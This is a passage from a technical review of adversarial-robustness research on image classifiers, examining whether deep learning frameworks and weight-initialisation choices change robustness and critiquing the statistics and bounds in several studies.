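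A half-point gain from a kernel, initialiser or number format is thus about as large as the effect of retuning one minor hyperparameter. This complicates step 2 of the procedure, because a new initialiser or precision can change which learning rate works best. Keeping the baseline's learning rate then handicaps the new setting, but tuning only the new arm favours it unfairly. The clean solution is to run the comparison twice, first with everything fixed and then after searching the same small grid of learning rates and weight decays in both arms, using validation images to choose the best combination for each.

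## Whether the same network is equally robust in different frameworks

Researchers who compared the same network in several frameworks found differences in robustness, but the most robust framework changed from study to study, and often from one network to the next within a study. The comparisons also used standard training, weak attacks and a single trained network per framework, so they cannot separate the effect of the framework from that of the random seed. Better evidence comes incidentally from people who rebuilt adversarial-training recipes in another framework and got nearly the same robust accuracy.

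### The 2019 comparison of four frameworks

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment*, trained four image networks in each of four frameworks: TensorFlow, PyTorch, Microsoft's CNTK and Apache's MXNet. They trained two small networks, LeNet-1 and LeNet-5, to classify MNIST digits, and ResNet-20 and the much larger VGG-16 to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They used standard training and kept each network's learning rate, number of epochs, optimiser and batch size the same in every framework.

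They then picked 1,000 images per dataset that all the networks classified correctly, and attacked them with FGSM, a single-pixel attack and the Boundary attack. The single-pixel attack changes one pixel, for example from white to black, without using gradients. The Boundary attack uses only the predicted class. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping a step only if the network still misclassifies the image. Guo and colleagues ran each attack ten times and averaged its success rate, the share of images on which it changed the network's prediction.

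CNTK was the most robust framework on LeNet-1, LeNet-5 and VGG-16, while PyTorch and MXNet tended to be the most vulnerable. The Boundary attack succeeded on every image in every framework. These results prompted an open question about improving robustness "from the perspective of engineering DL frameworks", but the paper did not propose a part of the framework to change. Microsoft has since stopped developing CNTK, so the result is useful only if someone can find out which part of CNTK made it more robust.

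### What the robustness score measures

The ranking rests on a score that Guo and colleagues defined for the purpose. Take one network and one attack A, and let S be the attack's success rate in a given framework. The score for that attack is

P = (S − min) / (max − min)

where min and max are the lowest and highest success rates among the four frameworks. If all four rates are equal, P is zero. The total score R is the sum of P over the three attacks, and a lower R means a more robust network.

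This formula discards the size of the differences. Two very different sets of results get the same score:

| | Framework A | Framework B | Framework C | Framework D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates, nearly equal | 60% | 61% | 62% | 63% |
| Success rates, far apart | 0% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Score P in both cases | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

In the first row the frameworks are practically tied, and with 1,000 images each rate has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. In the second row one framework withstands every attack and another withstands none. CNTK scored 0.01, 0.00 and 0.02 on the three networks where it came first, which means that every attack that distinguished between frameworks had its lowest, or almost its lowest, success rate against CNTK. The scores do not show whether the margin was half a point or fifty points, and the success rates themselves appear only in a chart.

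The Boundary attack adds nothing to the score, because equal rates give P = 0. The attack starts from a misclassified image and keeps it misclassified throughout, so it succeeds on any network, however robust. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati (2021), in *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms*, point out that its success rate should always be 100%. That rate therefore doesn't support Guo and colleagues' inference that networks from every framework are still vulnerable to advanced attacks. A comparison of frameworks should instead have reported the distance between the final image and the original, which does vary.

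The ranking therefore depends on two weak attacks, FGSM and the single-pixel attack. *An Orchestrated Empirical Study on Deep Learning Frameworks and Platforms* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, gives settings for the same attacks. FGSM used a hundred step sizes up to 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, about three times the customary CIFAR-10 budget. Even at the customary budget, a strong attack leaves a CIFAR-10 network from standard training with almost no accuracy. If the 2019 study used similar settings, PGD or AutoAttack would probably have reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to near zero in all four frameworks, leaving them too close to rank.

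### One network per framework

Guo and colleagues trained each network five times per framework but kept only the run with the highest validation accuracy, so each robustness result for a network in a given framework comes from a single set of weights. They repeated each attack ten times, but this measures the randomness of the attack, not of training. FGSM as described has no randomness, so repeating it on the same weights gives practically the same result.

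Standard training can produce large differences in robustness from seed to seed, as Le and Cao found for certified accuracy. Certified accuracy differs from resistance to FGSM, but their result suggests that one network per framework is far too few.

CNTK's three wins out of four are weak evidence of a real difference between the frameworks. If all four frameworks were equally good and the winner on each network were an independent random draw, a particular framework would have a 5% chance of coming first on at least three of the four networks. The chance that any one of the four frameworks would do so is about 20%.

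The study also miscounts its attack configurations. It reports 360 from four networks, four frameworks, three attacks and ten repetitions, but the product is 480. The 2018 version covered three frameworks, for which 360 is correct, so the old total was probably left in by mistake. The error does not affect the ranking.

### Differences in training that nobody isolated

If the framework did cause CNTK's lead, we cannot tell which setting was responsible, because Guo and colleagues never swapped one component, such as the initialiser, while holding the rest fixed. Using the same seed in every framework would not have given the networks the same starting weights, since frameworks turn a seed into random numbers differently and have different default initialisers.

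Accuracy on unaltered images suggests that training went differently across frameworks. VGG-16 reached 82.77% in CNTK, 84.70% in TensorFlow, 86.12% in PyTorch and 86.52% in MXNet. The CNTK version was the most robust and the least accurate, while PyTorch and MXNet, whose networks tended to be more vulnerable, had the most accurate versions. A network that has fitted its training data less closely may be harder for FGSM to fool for reasons unrelated to kernels or number formats. This doesn't explain the differences in robustness for the two LeNets, whose accuracy varied by less than a tenth of a percentage point between frameworks.

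The 2018 version shows a similar pattern. It compared TensorFlow with Theano, a framework from the University of Montreal, and Torch, the predecessor of PyTorch. For the robustness test, Guo and colleagues chose one well-trained copy of each network per framework. On CIFAR-10, the copies had trained for different numbers of epochs. The table gives each copy's accuracy on unaltered images, with its number of training epochs in brackets.

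| Network | TensorFlow | Theano | Torch | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 98.5% (50) | 98.5% (50) | 98.6% (50) | Torch |
| LeNet-5 | 98.8% (60) | 99.0% (60) | 98.5% (60) | Theano |
| ResNet-20 | 83.1% (70) | 83.6% (80) | 83.9% (85) | TensorFlow |
| VGG-16 | 82.6% (85) | 83.4% (95) | 86.4% (95) | TensorFlow |

Each framework was the most robust on at least one network. Torch was the most robust on LeNet-1 but had the worst possible score, 2, on VGG-16. TensorFlow was the most robust on both CIFAR-10 networks, where its copies had trained for the fewest epochs and had the lowest accuracy. Shorter training could account for those two results. On MNIST, the most robust copy was also the most accurate, by a margin of 10 to 20 test images over the runner-up.

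Success rates also differ from robust accuracy. Guo and colleagues attacked only images that all the networks classified correctly, so the success rates leave out images that a network misclassified without any attack. That makes sense for studying the attacks, but it favours a framework whose networks are less accurate to begin with.

### The conversion that cost eight points

Guo and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of training from those of run-time arithmetic. In the 2019 study they used the conversion tool MMdnn to move networks trained in TensorFlow to the other three frameworks. The weights stayed the same, so the predictions should have too. Accuracy did not change in most cases, but ResNet-20's fell from 82.66% in TensorFlow to 74.35% in CNTK on 10,000 test images.

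To find out why, Guo and colleagues compared the outputs of each layer on images where the two versions disagreed. After the first activation layer, the values they printed agreed to within 0.0000004. At the last layer, TensorFlow gave class 0 a value of 5.76 and CNTK gave it 1.92, so the prediction changed to class 8. They concluded that small computing differences between the frameworks had grown from layer to layer.

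Rounding is unlikely to explain the gap at the last layer. If it did, rounding alone could change a network's behaviour drastically, and the choice of kernel would matter a great deal for robustness. But an error of 0.0000004 would have to grow about ten million times to reach the size of that gap, more than doubling at each of the 19 remaining layers. A network that amplified random errors so strongly would be disrupted by changing its pixels by a single grey level, an error about ten thousand times larger, and could hardly classify 82.66% of new photographs correctly.

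Other results in the same study support this. A second trained copy of ResNet-20 scored 83.05% on a server and between 83.04% and 83.09% on two iPhones and an iPad, which have different chips and use Apple's own software. With its weights rounded to 8 bits, which is tens of thousands of times coarser than FP32, it scored between 82.93% and 83.06% on six mobile devices. Guo and colleagues also generated 28,000 altered images to expose differences between the original networks and their converted versions. On those images, moving the unrounded ResNet-20 to Apple's devices lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points, whereas the conversion to CNTK lowered accuracy by 8.3 points on ordinary test images.

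A mismatched operator would explain the drop more easily. An operator is a step in a network, such as a convolution, and two frameworks can define the same-named operator differently. For example, a 3 × 3 filter that moves two pixels at a time across a 32-pixel-wide layer needs one extra column of zeros as padding. TensorFlow adds it on the right. If the converted network has it on the left, every position of the filter shifts by one pixel. ResNet-20 first uses such a filter several layers in, so the two versions' outputs would match almost perfectly in the early layers but not in the later ones. Guo and colleagues did not trace the CNTK drop to a particular operator, so padding is only one possible cause.

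They did, however, see the same symptoms from a bug when they moved ResNet-20 to web browsers with TensorFlow.js. Accuracy fell from 82.66% to 77.08% in Chrome, Firefox and Safari. The first layer again agreed to about seven digits, and the gap widened with depth. The TensorFlow.js developers acknowledged an error in how their graphics code handled 1 × 1 convolutions. In the 2018 version, ResNet-20 had kept its full 83.05% accuracy in Chrome, and networks that Guo and colleagues converted from Theano to Torch and TensorFlow gave identical predictions.

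A simple way to tell the two explanations apart is to run both versions of the network in 64-bit arithmetic on the same image. Rounding errors shrink by a factor of several hundred million, so a gap due to rounding practically disappears, while a gap due to mismatched padding or a wrong constant remains. This check is worth making before any adaptive attack that loads trained weights into a second framework. If the converted network computes a different function, perturbations made on it may fail against the original, making the original look more robust than it is.

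### Two other comparisons with different winners

*Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used FGSM to attack MNIST networks from TensorFlow, Caffe, Theano and Torch. The TensorFlow and Theano networks were consistently more vulnerable than those from Caffe and Torch. This does not fit well with the 2018 results of Guo's group, in which Torch had the least robust LeNet-5 and TensorFlow the most robust VGG-16.

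Wei and colleagues attributed the difference to the features each network had learned, and showed that the digits most vulnerable to attack differed between Caffe and Torch. But they found similar shifts within TensorFlow alone. Using an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, they tested a network after 1, 10 and 30 epochs of training. The digits 1 and 9 were the easiest to attack after 10 epochs, and 1 and 6 after 30. Halving or doubling the number of features in the network's layers also changed the pattern of weaknesses. A difference in this pattern between frameworks is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a framework effect.

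FGSM may also have suited some of the networks better than others. Wei and colleagues noticed that taking the sign of the gradient discarded much of the information in the Torch network's gradients, and suggested this as a reason for the attack's low success there. If they are right, a multi-step attack would have narrowed the gap. For this comparison, they give training settings only for TensorFlow, so it is unclear how closely the networks matched. Several of the same researchers had compared the default training settings of TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Frameworks* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2018).

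Eslami Abyane and Hemmati compared TensorFlow with PyTorch on 3,000 ImageNet photographs and found that neither was more robust overall. They used FGSM, a ten-step version of FGSM and the Boundary attack. With MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50, TensorFlow was more robust to the two gradient attacks and PyTorch to the Boundary attack. With InceptionV3, the results were reversed.

The study used ready-made weights from each framework's public collection instead of training the networks itself. Different people had therefore trained the two versions of each network, probably with different recipes, and the versions took pixel values on different scales. The comparison therefore reveals little about how a framework affects training.

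The study by Eslami Abyane and Hemmati is more informative about running a finished network. They made the adversarial images on a computer, saved them as 8-bit image files and gave them to the same networks on a phone. The gradient attacks succeeded almost equally often on both devices, despite the different software and processor. The largest exception was a drop of 12.5% in the Boundary attack's success against PyTorch's MobileNetV2. That attack ends as close as it can to the border between two classes, where tiny changes matter most. Its success rates were already well below 100% on the computer, because rounding the pixels to 8 bits had pushed many images back across the border.

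Another result has the same problem. When Eslami Abyane and Hemmati rounded the networks' weights and activations to 8 bits after training, median attack success fell by 3.55 points for FGSM, 2.43 for the ten-step attack and 23.77 for the Boundary attack. They recommended such rounding as a low-overhead defence. But they made all the adversarial images on the unrounded networks, so they did not test an attacker who has the rounded network and makes new images for it.

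### Adversarial training rebuilt in another framework

None of these comparisons used adversarial training. The evidence on adversarial training comes from people who were reproducing a published recipe and happened to use a different framework.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, wrote their training code in JAX and ran it on TPUs. They first checked it against two earlier results whose public code is in PyTorch. With ordinary adversarial training, their WideResNet-34-20 had a robust accuracy of 52.91% on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.38% for a network by Rice and colleagues with the same settings. With TRADES and extra unlabelled images, they got 59.45%, compared with 59.47% for Carmon and colleagues. They tested all four networks with the same strong sequence of attacks, combining parts of AutoAttack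 with another multi-step attack.

The larger of the two gaps is 0.47 points. To see how much robust accuracy varied by chance, Gowal and colleagues trained a smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, ten times in each setting. Its robust accuracy was 50.80 ± 0.23% without extra images and 58.41 ± 0.25% with them. If ±0.23 is a standard deviation and also holds for the larger network, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.23, or about 0.33 points. The 0.47-point gap is only 1.4 times that, so chance could easily have produced it.

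These figures also limit how large a framework effect could be. The 95% interval for JAX minus PyTorch runs from about −1.1 to +0.2 points for the first pair and from −0.7 to +0.7 for the second. The intervals cover the combined effect of everything that differed, including kernels, hardware and, according to Gowal and colleagues, possibly slight differences in preprocessing and initialisation. Some effects could have cancelled out, and there are only two pairs of networks. Still, for well-tuned adversarial training, the total effect of moving from PyTorch to JAX was probably about a point at most. The spread between runs may be somewhat wider with other recipes. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), a later study by the same group, ten runs of a WideResNet-28-10 gave 54.44 ± 0.39%.

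Rahul Rade (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness*, has since published an unofficial PyTorch version of the JAX code and warned users to expect about 0.5% lower robust accuracy than in the 2020 paper. Rade attributed the gap to the data, because the original used extra images that are not public. This is plausible, but the difference in data means the comparison cannot be used to detect a framework effect of half a point in either direction.

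*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a less successful attempt to reproduce another recipe from Gowal's group. The new network reached 59.92% under AutoAttack, 3.7 points below the 63.58% originally reported. The researchers carefully checked their code, architecture and hyperparameters but did not find the cause. They suspected that such recipes are sensitive to small changes in the training set-up. If someone rebuilds a recipe in another framework and robustness changes by a few points, the framework may therefore not be the cause.

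One detail they took from Rade shows how a framework's design can cause such a gap. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values by their mean and variance in the current batch, and keeps running averages of both for use after training. In PyTorch, every forward pass in training mode updates these averages, including the passes that only serve to build the attack. With ten attack steps per batch, ten out of eleven updates would come from images that the network never trains on. In Haiku, the JAX library that Gowal and colleagues used, the programmer receives the new averages as an output and can ignore them. Rade recommended leaving the averages unchanged during the attack. Code translated literally from JAX to PyTorch without this precaution would train a different network, even with identical kernels, initialisers and precision.

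Converting trained weights between frameworks seems less of a problem than it was in 2019. According to *deepmind adversarial robustness*, a copy of the group's code page, the trained networks are available for both JAX and PyTorch, although the official training code exists only in JAX. The page lists the best CIFAR-100 network at 69.15% accuracy on unaltered images and 36.88% under AutoAttack. RobustBench, which runs in PyTorch, lists the same figures. The match is reassuring, but it would prove little if both pages took their figures from the same evaluation.

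### The comparison that is still missing

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained the same network adversarially in current versions of PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow and attacked all the trained models with AutoAttack. The direct comparisons are from 2018 to 2021, and most of the frameworks in them, including CNTK, MXNet, Theano, Caffe and Torch, are no longer in active development. Even if CNTK's lead in 2019 was real, it may have depended on defaults that no current framework shares.

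Such a study would need only modest compute. If the spread is 0.23 points, as Gowal and colleagues measured, then by the formula given earlier an experimenter needs four runs per framework to detect a difference of half a point, or five if the spread is estimated from the same runs. Gowal and colleagues trained their WideResNet-28-10 in about an hour and a half on 32 TPU cores.

The harder part is making sure that the frameworks train the same network. An experimenter can check this by loading the same starting weights into both and comparing the logits, gradients and updated weights after one training step in 64-bit arithmetic. Any sizeable disagreement points to a difference in the code, such as padding or batch-normalisation momentum (0.1 in PyTorch is equivalent to 0.9 in Keras, TensorFlow's main interface). Once these agree, the experimenter can switch to normal precision and train both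 versions from the shared weights. If robust accuracy then differs by more than the variation between seeds, the gap would have to come from kernels, precision or hardware. If the gap appears only when each framework draws its own starting weights, the initialiser is the likely cause.

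## Choosing the scale of the initial weights

Frameworks differ in the size of the starting weights they draw by default, and several researchers have argued that larger starting weights make a trained network less robust to small changes in its input. Experiments on small networks with standard training mostly support this, and one found a gap of about 60 percentage points between initialisers on MNIST. However, the mathematical bounds behind the argument are too loose to predict how large the effect would be, and the experiments used neither adversarial training nor AutoAttack.

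### The formulas and the defaults

A unit in a linear layer multiplies each of its n_in inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If the inputs have a mean square of 1 and the weights are independent with mean zero and variance v, the sum has variance n_in · v. LeCun initialisation sets v to 1/n_in, so that signals keep their size from one layer to the next. The common activation function ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which halves the mean square, so He (Kaiming) initialisation doubles LeCun's variance to 2/n_in to compensate. Glorot (Xavier) initialisation replaces n_in in LeCun's formula with the average of the numbers of inputs and outputs, a compromise between preserving the size of signals in the forward pass and of gradients in the backward pass. Orthogonal initialisation draws a random matrix whose rows or columns are perpendicular and have length 1, then multiplies it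 by a chosen gain.

The table shows the results of these rules for a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs. The last column gives the largest factor by which the starting matrix can lengthen an input vector, which is about 2√(512v) for independent weights.

| Initialiser | Variance of each weight | Standard deviation | Largest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | 2 / n_in | 0.063 | 2.8 |
| LeCun | 1 / n_in | 0.044 | 2.0 |
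| Glorot (Keras default) | 2 / (n_in + n_out) | 0.044 | 2.0 |
| Orthogonal, gain 1 | 1 / max(n_in, n_out) | 0.044 | 1.0 |
| PyTorch default for linear layers | 1 / (3 n_in) | 0.026 | 1.2 |

PyTorch's *torch.nn.init* (2019) and Keras' *Layer weight initializers* give the same variances for the He and Glorot rules. Their normal distributions differ slightly in shape, because Keras redraws any weight more than two standard deviations from zero and PyTorch keeps it.

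PyTorch's default initialiser gives weights a sixth of the variance of He initialisation, although Kasimbeg and colleagues list it as kaiming_uniform, a name that suggests He's method. A post on PyTorch's forum, *How are layer weights and biases initialized by default?*, traces the difference to one argument. The He routine accepts a number a, meant for a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative values by a instead of removing them, and scales the weights by √(2/(1 + a²)). The linear layer calls the routine with a = √5, so the factor is √(1/3) instead of √2. PyTorch therefore draws the weights uniformly between −1/√n_in and 1/√n_in, as its documentation for the layer states. It draws the biases from the same range, whereas Keras' *Dense layer* starts them at zero.

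The defaults differ most in layers with few outputs. For example, the final layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 512 inputs and 10 outputs. Its weights start with a standard deviation of 0.062 under the Keras default and 0.026 under PyTorch's, a ratio of 2.4. A network's code can override either default, so an experimenter should measure the starting weights instead of relying on the documentation.

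### How the starting scale could outlast training

The usual argument begins with the norm of a weight matrix, ‖W‖, meaning the largest stretch in the table. ReLU never increases the distance between two values. If an attacker moves the input by a Euclidean distance ε, the output of a network with T layers therefore moves by at most

ε · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_T‖

For three 512 × 512 layers at the start of training, the product of the layers' spectral norms is about 23 under He initialisation, 8 under LeCun, 1.5 under PyTorch's default and 1 under orthogonal initialisation.

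A larger change in output does not by itself mean a less robust classifier. In a ReLU network with zero biases, multiplying every LeCun weight by √2 gives He weights. This scales every logit by the same positive factor, so the ranking of the classes stays the same for every image. The two untrained networks therefore have the same robust accuracy, although the bound for a three-layer network nearly triples. The starting scale can affect robust accuracy only through training.

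One possibility is that training leaves some of the starting weights unchanged. In the first layer, the gradient for a unit's weights is a weighted sum of the training images, so if a pixel is zero in every image, its weight gets no gradient. MNIST has such pixels near the edges, where no digit reaches. Without weight decay, the weights on those pixels keep their random starting values throughout training. They hardly affect accuracy on unaltered images, because the pixels are nearly always zero there too. But an attacker can brighten those pixels, and the effect on the first layer grows in proportion to the starting scale. Much the same applies to any pattern of pixels that hardly varies across the training images.

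Adversarial training should remove most of this leftover, because the training attack also changes those pixels, which gives their weights a gradient. Weight decay shrinks it too. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and batches of 128, each update multiplies the old weights by 0.99995. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, or about 39,000 updates, 14% of the starting value is left.

Batch normalisation, which most convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 use, weakens the link further. It rescales a layer's outputs, so doubling that layer's weights barely changes the result. But the gradient for those weights halves while their size doubles, so each update changes them by a quarter as much relative to their size. A larger starting scale in these layers therefore acts like a lower learning rate.

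Another possibility is lazy training, in which each weight stays close to its starting value. This can happen in a very wide network because tiny changes to many weights can add up to a good fit. The trained network then computes roughly its initial random function plus a learned correction. Two theoretical papers from 2022 examine what this would mean for robustness.

### Depth under LeCun and He initialisation

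Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, found that extra layers can make a network more or less sensitive, depending on the initialiser. They measured sensitivity by what they call perturbation stability:

P(f, ε) = E ‖ ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ (x − x̂) ‖

Here x̂ is a random point within distance ε of the image x, and E averages over images, random points and starting weights. A lower value means a less sensitive network. For a fully connected ReLU network with L layers of m units, d inputs and o outputs, they proved that in lazy training, up to a constant factor,

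P(f, ε) / ε ≤ ( √(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d) ) · γ^(L−2)

where γ is the standard deviation of the hidden layers' starting weights divided by He's. Under LeCun initialisation γ is 0.71, so the last factor shrinks with every added layer and reaches 1/16 in a ten-layer network. Under He initialisation γ is 1 and the last factor disappears. Depth then acts only through L³ in the first term, which makes the bound larger.

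Under He initialisation, how much depth harms robustness depends on width. For a ten-layer network on MNIST with 16,384 units per layer, the greatest width that Zhu and colleagues trained, the first term of the bound is about 0.00001 and the second is 0.11. Depth matters to the bound only when the cube of the number of layers, L³, is comparable to the width, m, as in a ten-layer network with about a thousand units per layer.

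Zhu and colleagues tested the prediction on fully connected networks of 2 to 10 layers, using standard training for 50 epochs. Sensitivity rose with depth under He initialisation and fell with depth under LeCun initialisation, as predicted from the bound.

That is weaker support for LeCun initialisation than it seems. At the start of training, the logits also shrink by a factor of 0.71 per layer, and so does the margin by which one class leads another. An attacker has to overcome this margin, so a network whose margin and sensitivity to perturbations are both sixteen times smaller is exactly as easy to fool. PyTorch's default has a γ of 0.41, and if the bound extends to its uniform distribution, a ten-layer network would have a factor of 1/1,296. The output of such a network barely changes with its input at the start, which makes the network hard to train. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this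 drawback for LeCun initialisation, where each ReLU layer loses half of the signal's energy.

Their measure also uses random perturbations. In d dimensions, a random perturbation changes a single output by about 1/√d as much as the worst perturbation of the same length, or about 1/28 as much on MNIST. Perturbation stability is therefore a reasonable guide to the average size of the gradient but not to robust accuracy.

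The paper also covers networks outside the lazy regime, whose weights start so small that training changes them by many times their initial size. Trained two-layer networks were much less sensitive with a starting standard deviation of 1/m² than with He initialisation. Here m is the number of units, so a thousand units give a standard deviation of 0.000001, compared with 0.045 under He. The paper's theorem for this case applies only early in training, when the outputs are still close to zero and so can change little.

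### What remains of the starting function

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, asked how much sensitivity to input changes a trained network retains from its random initial weights. They studied an idealised two-layer network with squared activations that learns a quadratic function from unlimited data. They measured sensitivity as the average squared length of the gradient, E‖∇ₓf(x)‖², divided by the same quantity for the target function.

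In lazy training, their network computes

f(x) = f_init(x) + 2 Σⱼ (x·wⱼ)(x·aⱼ) − c

where the wⱼ are the starting weights, the aⱼ are the learned changes, c is a learned constant and f_init(x) = Σⱼ zⱼ(x·wⱼ)² is the starting function, with random output weights zⱼ. Dohmatob and Bietti's theorem compares this network with one that lacks the term f_init. On average over random starts, both have the same test error, but the sensitivity of f_init adds to that of the trained network. In simulations with 450 inputs, they held the starting weights fixed and varied the size of the target function. When the target was small relative to the start, the trained network was markedly less robust and its test error did not change.

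If the theorem is right, a badly scaled initialiser could harm robustness without lowering ordinary accuracy. But the theorem's claims about robustness and accuracy are hard to reconcile. Setting aⱼ = −zⱼwⱼ/2 makes the learned sum equal to −f_init(x), so training can cancel the starting function exactly. With unlimited data, training that reaches the best fit should therefore arrive at the same function, with the same sensitivity, whether or not f_init was there. If training stops before it has cancelled f_init, the remainder should increase the test error too.

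The idea makes more sense when data is limited, because the training images then leave some directions unconstrained, as with MNIST's dark border pixels. Dohmatob and Bietti's results also suggest the problem is specific to lazy training. When they trained the hidden weights fully, the network converged to the best available approximation of the target from any random start.

### A bound that includes the starting weights

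*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case for changing the initialiser. It mainly covers graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, but it also gives a bound for ordinary neural networks.

The derivation combines the product of norms above with a limit on how far training can enlarge each matrix. Let W₀ be a layer's starting weights, W_t its weights after t updates and W* the local optimum that training approaches. Ennadir and colleagues assume that the gradient's length is at most β‖W_t − W*‖ for some constant β, and that the learning rate η is at most 1/β. One update then gives

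‖W_{t+1}‖ ≤ ‖W_t‖ + ηβ‖W_t − W*‖ ≤ 2‖W_t‖ + ‖W*‖

Repeating this t times gives ‖W_t‖ ≤ 2ᵗ‖W₀‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹‖W*‖. Substituting that into the product of norms gives the bound on how far the output can move:

γ = ε · ∏ᵢ ( 2ᵗ‖W₀⁽ⁱ⁾‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹‖W*⁽ⁱ⁾‖ )

with one factor for each layer i. (This γ has nothing to do with Zhu and colleagues' ratio.)

For two layers, ten updates and ‖W*‖ = 3, each layer's factor in the bound is 1,024 + 6,144 = 7,168 when ‖W₀‖ = 1, and 2,048 + 6,144 = 8,192 when ‖W₀‖ = 2. Doubling the starting norm therefore multiplies each factor by 8/7, which over two layers loosens the bound by 31%, since (8/7)² ≈ 1.31. For attacks that add or remove links in a graph, the product of norms enters the bound almost squared, so the same doubling would loosen it by about 71%.

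Ennadir and colleagues conclude that smaller starting weights and fewer training epochs should make a network more robust. They add that setting all weights to zero would give the smallest bound, but the network would learn poorly.

### Why the bound predicts little

The bound is far too large to be useful. In the example with ‖W₀‖ = 1, it is about 51 million times ε, whereas the product of norms for a network that had reached W* would be 9. Both terms of every layer contain the factor 2ᵗ, so the whole bound is multiplied by 2ᵗ once per layer, which does not change the comparison between initial weights. For a two-layer network after 300 updates, these factors multiply to about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

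Ennadir and colleagues point out that (1 + ηβ)ᵗ can replace 2ᵗ, and that for a small learning rate this is roughly 1 + tηβ, which grows only linearly. But this approximation holds only when tηβ is small, and the factor itself grows exponentially with t. If ηβ is 0.01, the factor after 300 updates is about 20, while the approximation gives 4.

They also derived a bound for a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards in every direction and so has a single minimum. Each layer's factor becomes

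(1 − μ/β)ᵗ‖W₀‖ + 2‖W*‖

where μ measures the least curvature. The starting weights now fade. With μ/β = 0.01 and 300 updates, doubling ‖W₀‖ from 1 to 2 loosens the two-layer bound by 1.6% instead of 31%. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so this version does not describe them either. But it shows that the predicted influence of the start depends almost entirely on an assumption about the loss.

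More fundamentally, a looser upper bound does not make a network less robust, because the true change in output can stay the same or fall while the bound rises. The comparison also treats W* as fixed, whereas two initialisations may lead to optima with different norms. And the bound limits changes in the outputs without accounting for the margin between classes, so it has the same problem as Zhu and colleagues' measure. The argument for small starting weights therefore depends on the experiments.

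### Graph networks and handwritten digits

Most of Ennadir and colleagues' experiments used citation networks, including Cora, with 2,708 papers in seven classes, and CiteSeer, with 3,327 in six. The classifier was a two-layer graph network with 16 hidden features. They trained it for 300 epochs and repeated each experiment ten times. The attacker could add or remove links, and the limit on changes ranged from 10% to 40% of the links in the graph. They used two attacks, a version of PGD for graphs and Mettack, which uses gradients computed through the training process.

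Larger starting weights made the attacks more successful, whether the weights came from a normal, uniform or scaled orthogonal distribution. At attack budgets of 30% and 40%, the gap between the best and worst standard deviation was 5 to 15 percentage points. Initialisation also affected two graph networks with built-in defences, clearly on the CiteSeer and ACM datasets but only slightly on Cora.

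Tests with two further attacks used standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.9 for the initial weights. On Cora, which describes each paper by 1,433 features, Glorot's rule gives a standard deviation of 0.037 for a first layer with 16 outputs. The smallest value tested was nearly three times that, and the largest was 24 times. The results are therefore good evidence that oversized starting weights harm this kind of network, but much weaker evidence for choosing between two sensible defaults.

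As training continued, accuracy under attack rose, peaked and then declined, while accuracy on the unaltered graph levelled off. Ennadir and colleagues suggest stopping near the peak. A comparison of initialisers should therefore report the whole curve or use validation data to choose each network's checkpoint, since larger initial weights could only be moving the peak to a different epoch.

The largest effect came from an ordinary network on MNIST. Ennadir and colleagues compared uniform, orthogonal, He and Glorot initialisation. All four gave similar accuracy on unaltered digits, but under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.1, the best was about 60 points more accurate than the worst. Seed noise is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

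The weights on MNIST's dark border pixels are a plausible explanation. They would produce the same pattern, with equal accuracy on clean digits and a gap in accuracy under attack that widens with the attack budget. An experimenter could test this by setting those weights to zero after training, or by preventing the attack from changing pixels that are black in every training image. If the gap closed, the initialiser would have affected robustness only through weights that training never used, and weight decay or adversarial training would be an easier fix.

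The attack settings are another reason to doubt the results. PGD ran for 100 steps with a step size of 0.1, equal to the whole perturbation budget. If it used the sign of the gradient, as PGD usually does on images, each step moved a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget or back. Mądry and colleagues used steps a quarter the size of their budget on CIFAR-10. An attack with steps as large as the budget can miss adversarial examples, and may miss more on some networks than on others. Large initial weights can also lead to large logits and so to gradient masking, as in defensive distillation. AutoAttack would have helped to detect both problems.

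Even if the 60 points are entirely real, they come from networks with standard training. Adversarial training already gives large gains on MNIST at bigger budgets, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed with FGSM at 0.25. Ennadir and colleagues did not test whether changing the initialiser adds to those gains.

### Whether small starting weights lead to robust solutions

Very small starting weights should avoid any random sensitivity that large ones leave behind. But theory suggests that they would not be enough to make a network robust, because standard training can settle on a fragile solution from any starting weights.

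*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks when the training examples are nearly perpendicular to one another. The examples lie at distance √d from the origin, where d is the input dimension. A robust network exists for such data. It has one unit per example, which responds to that example and to none of the others, so an attacker has to move an example by a distance proportional to √d to change its class.

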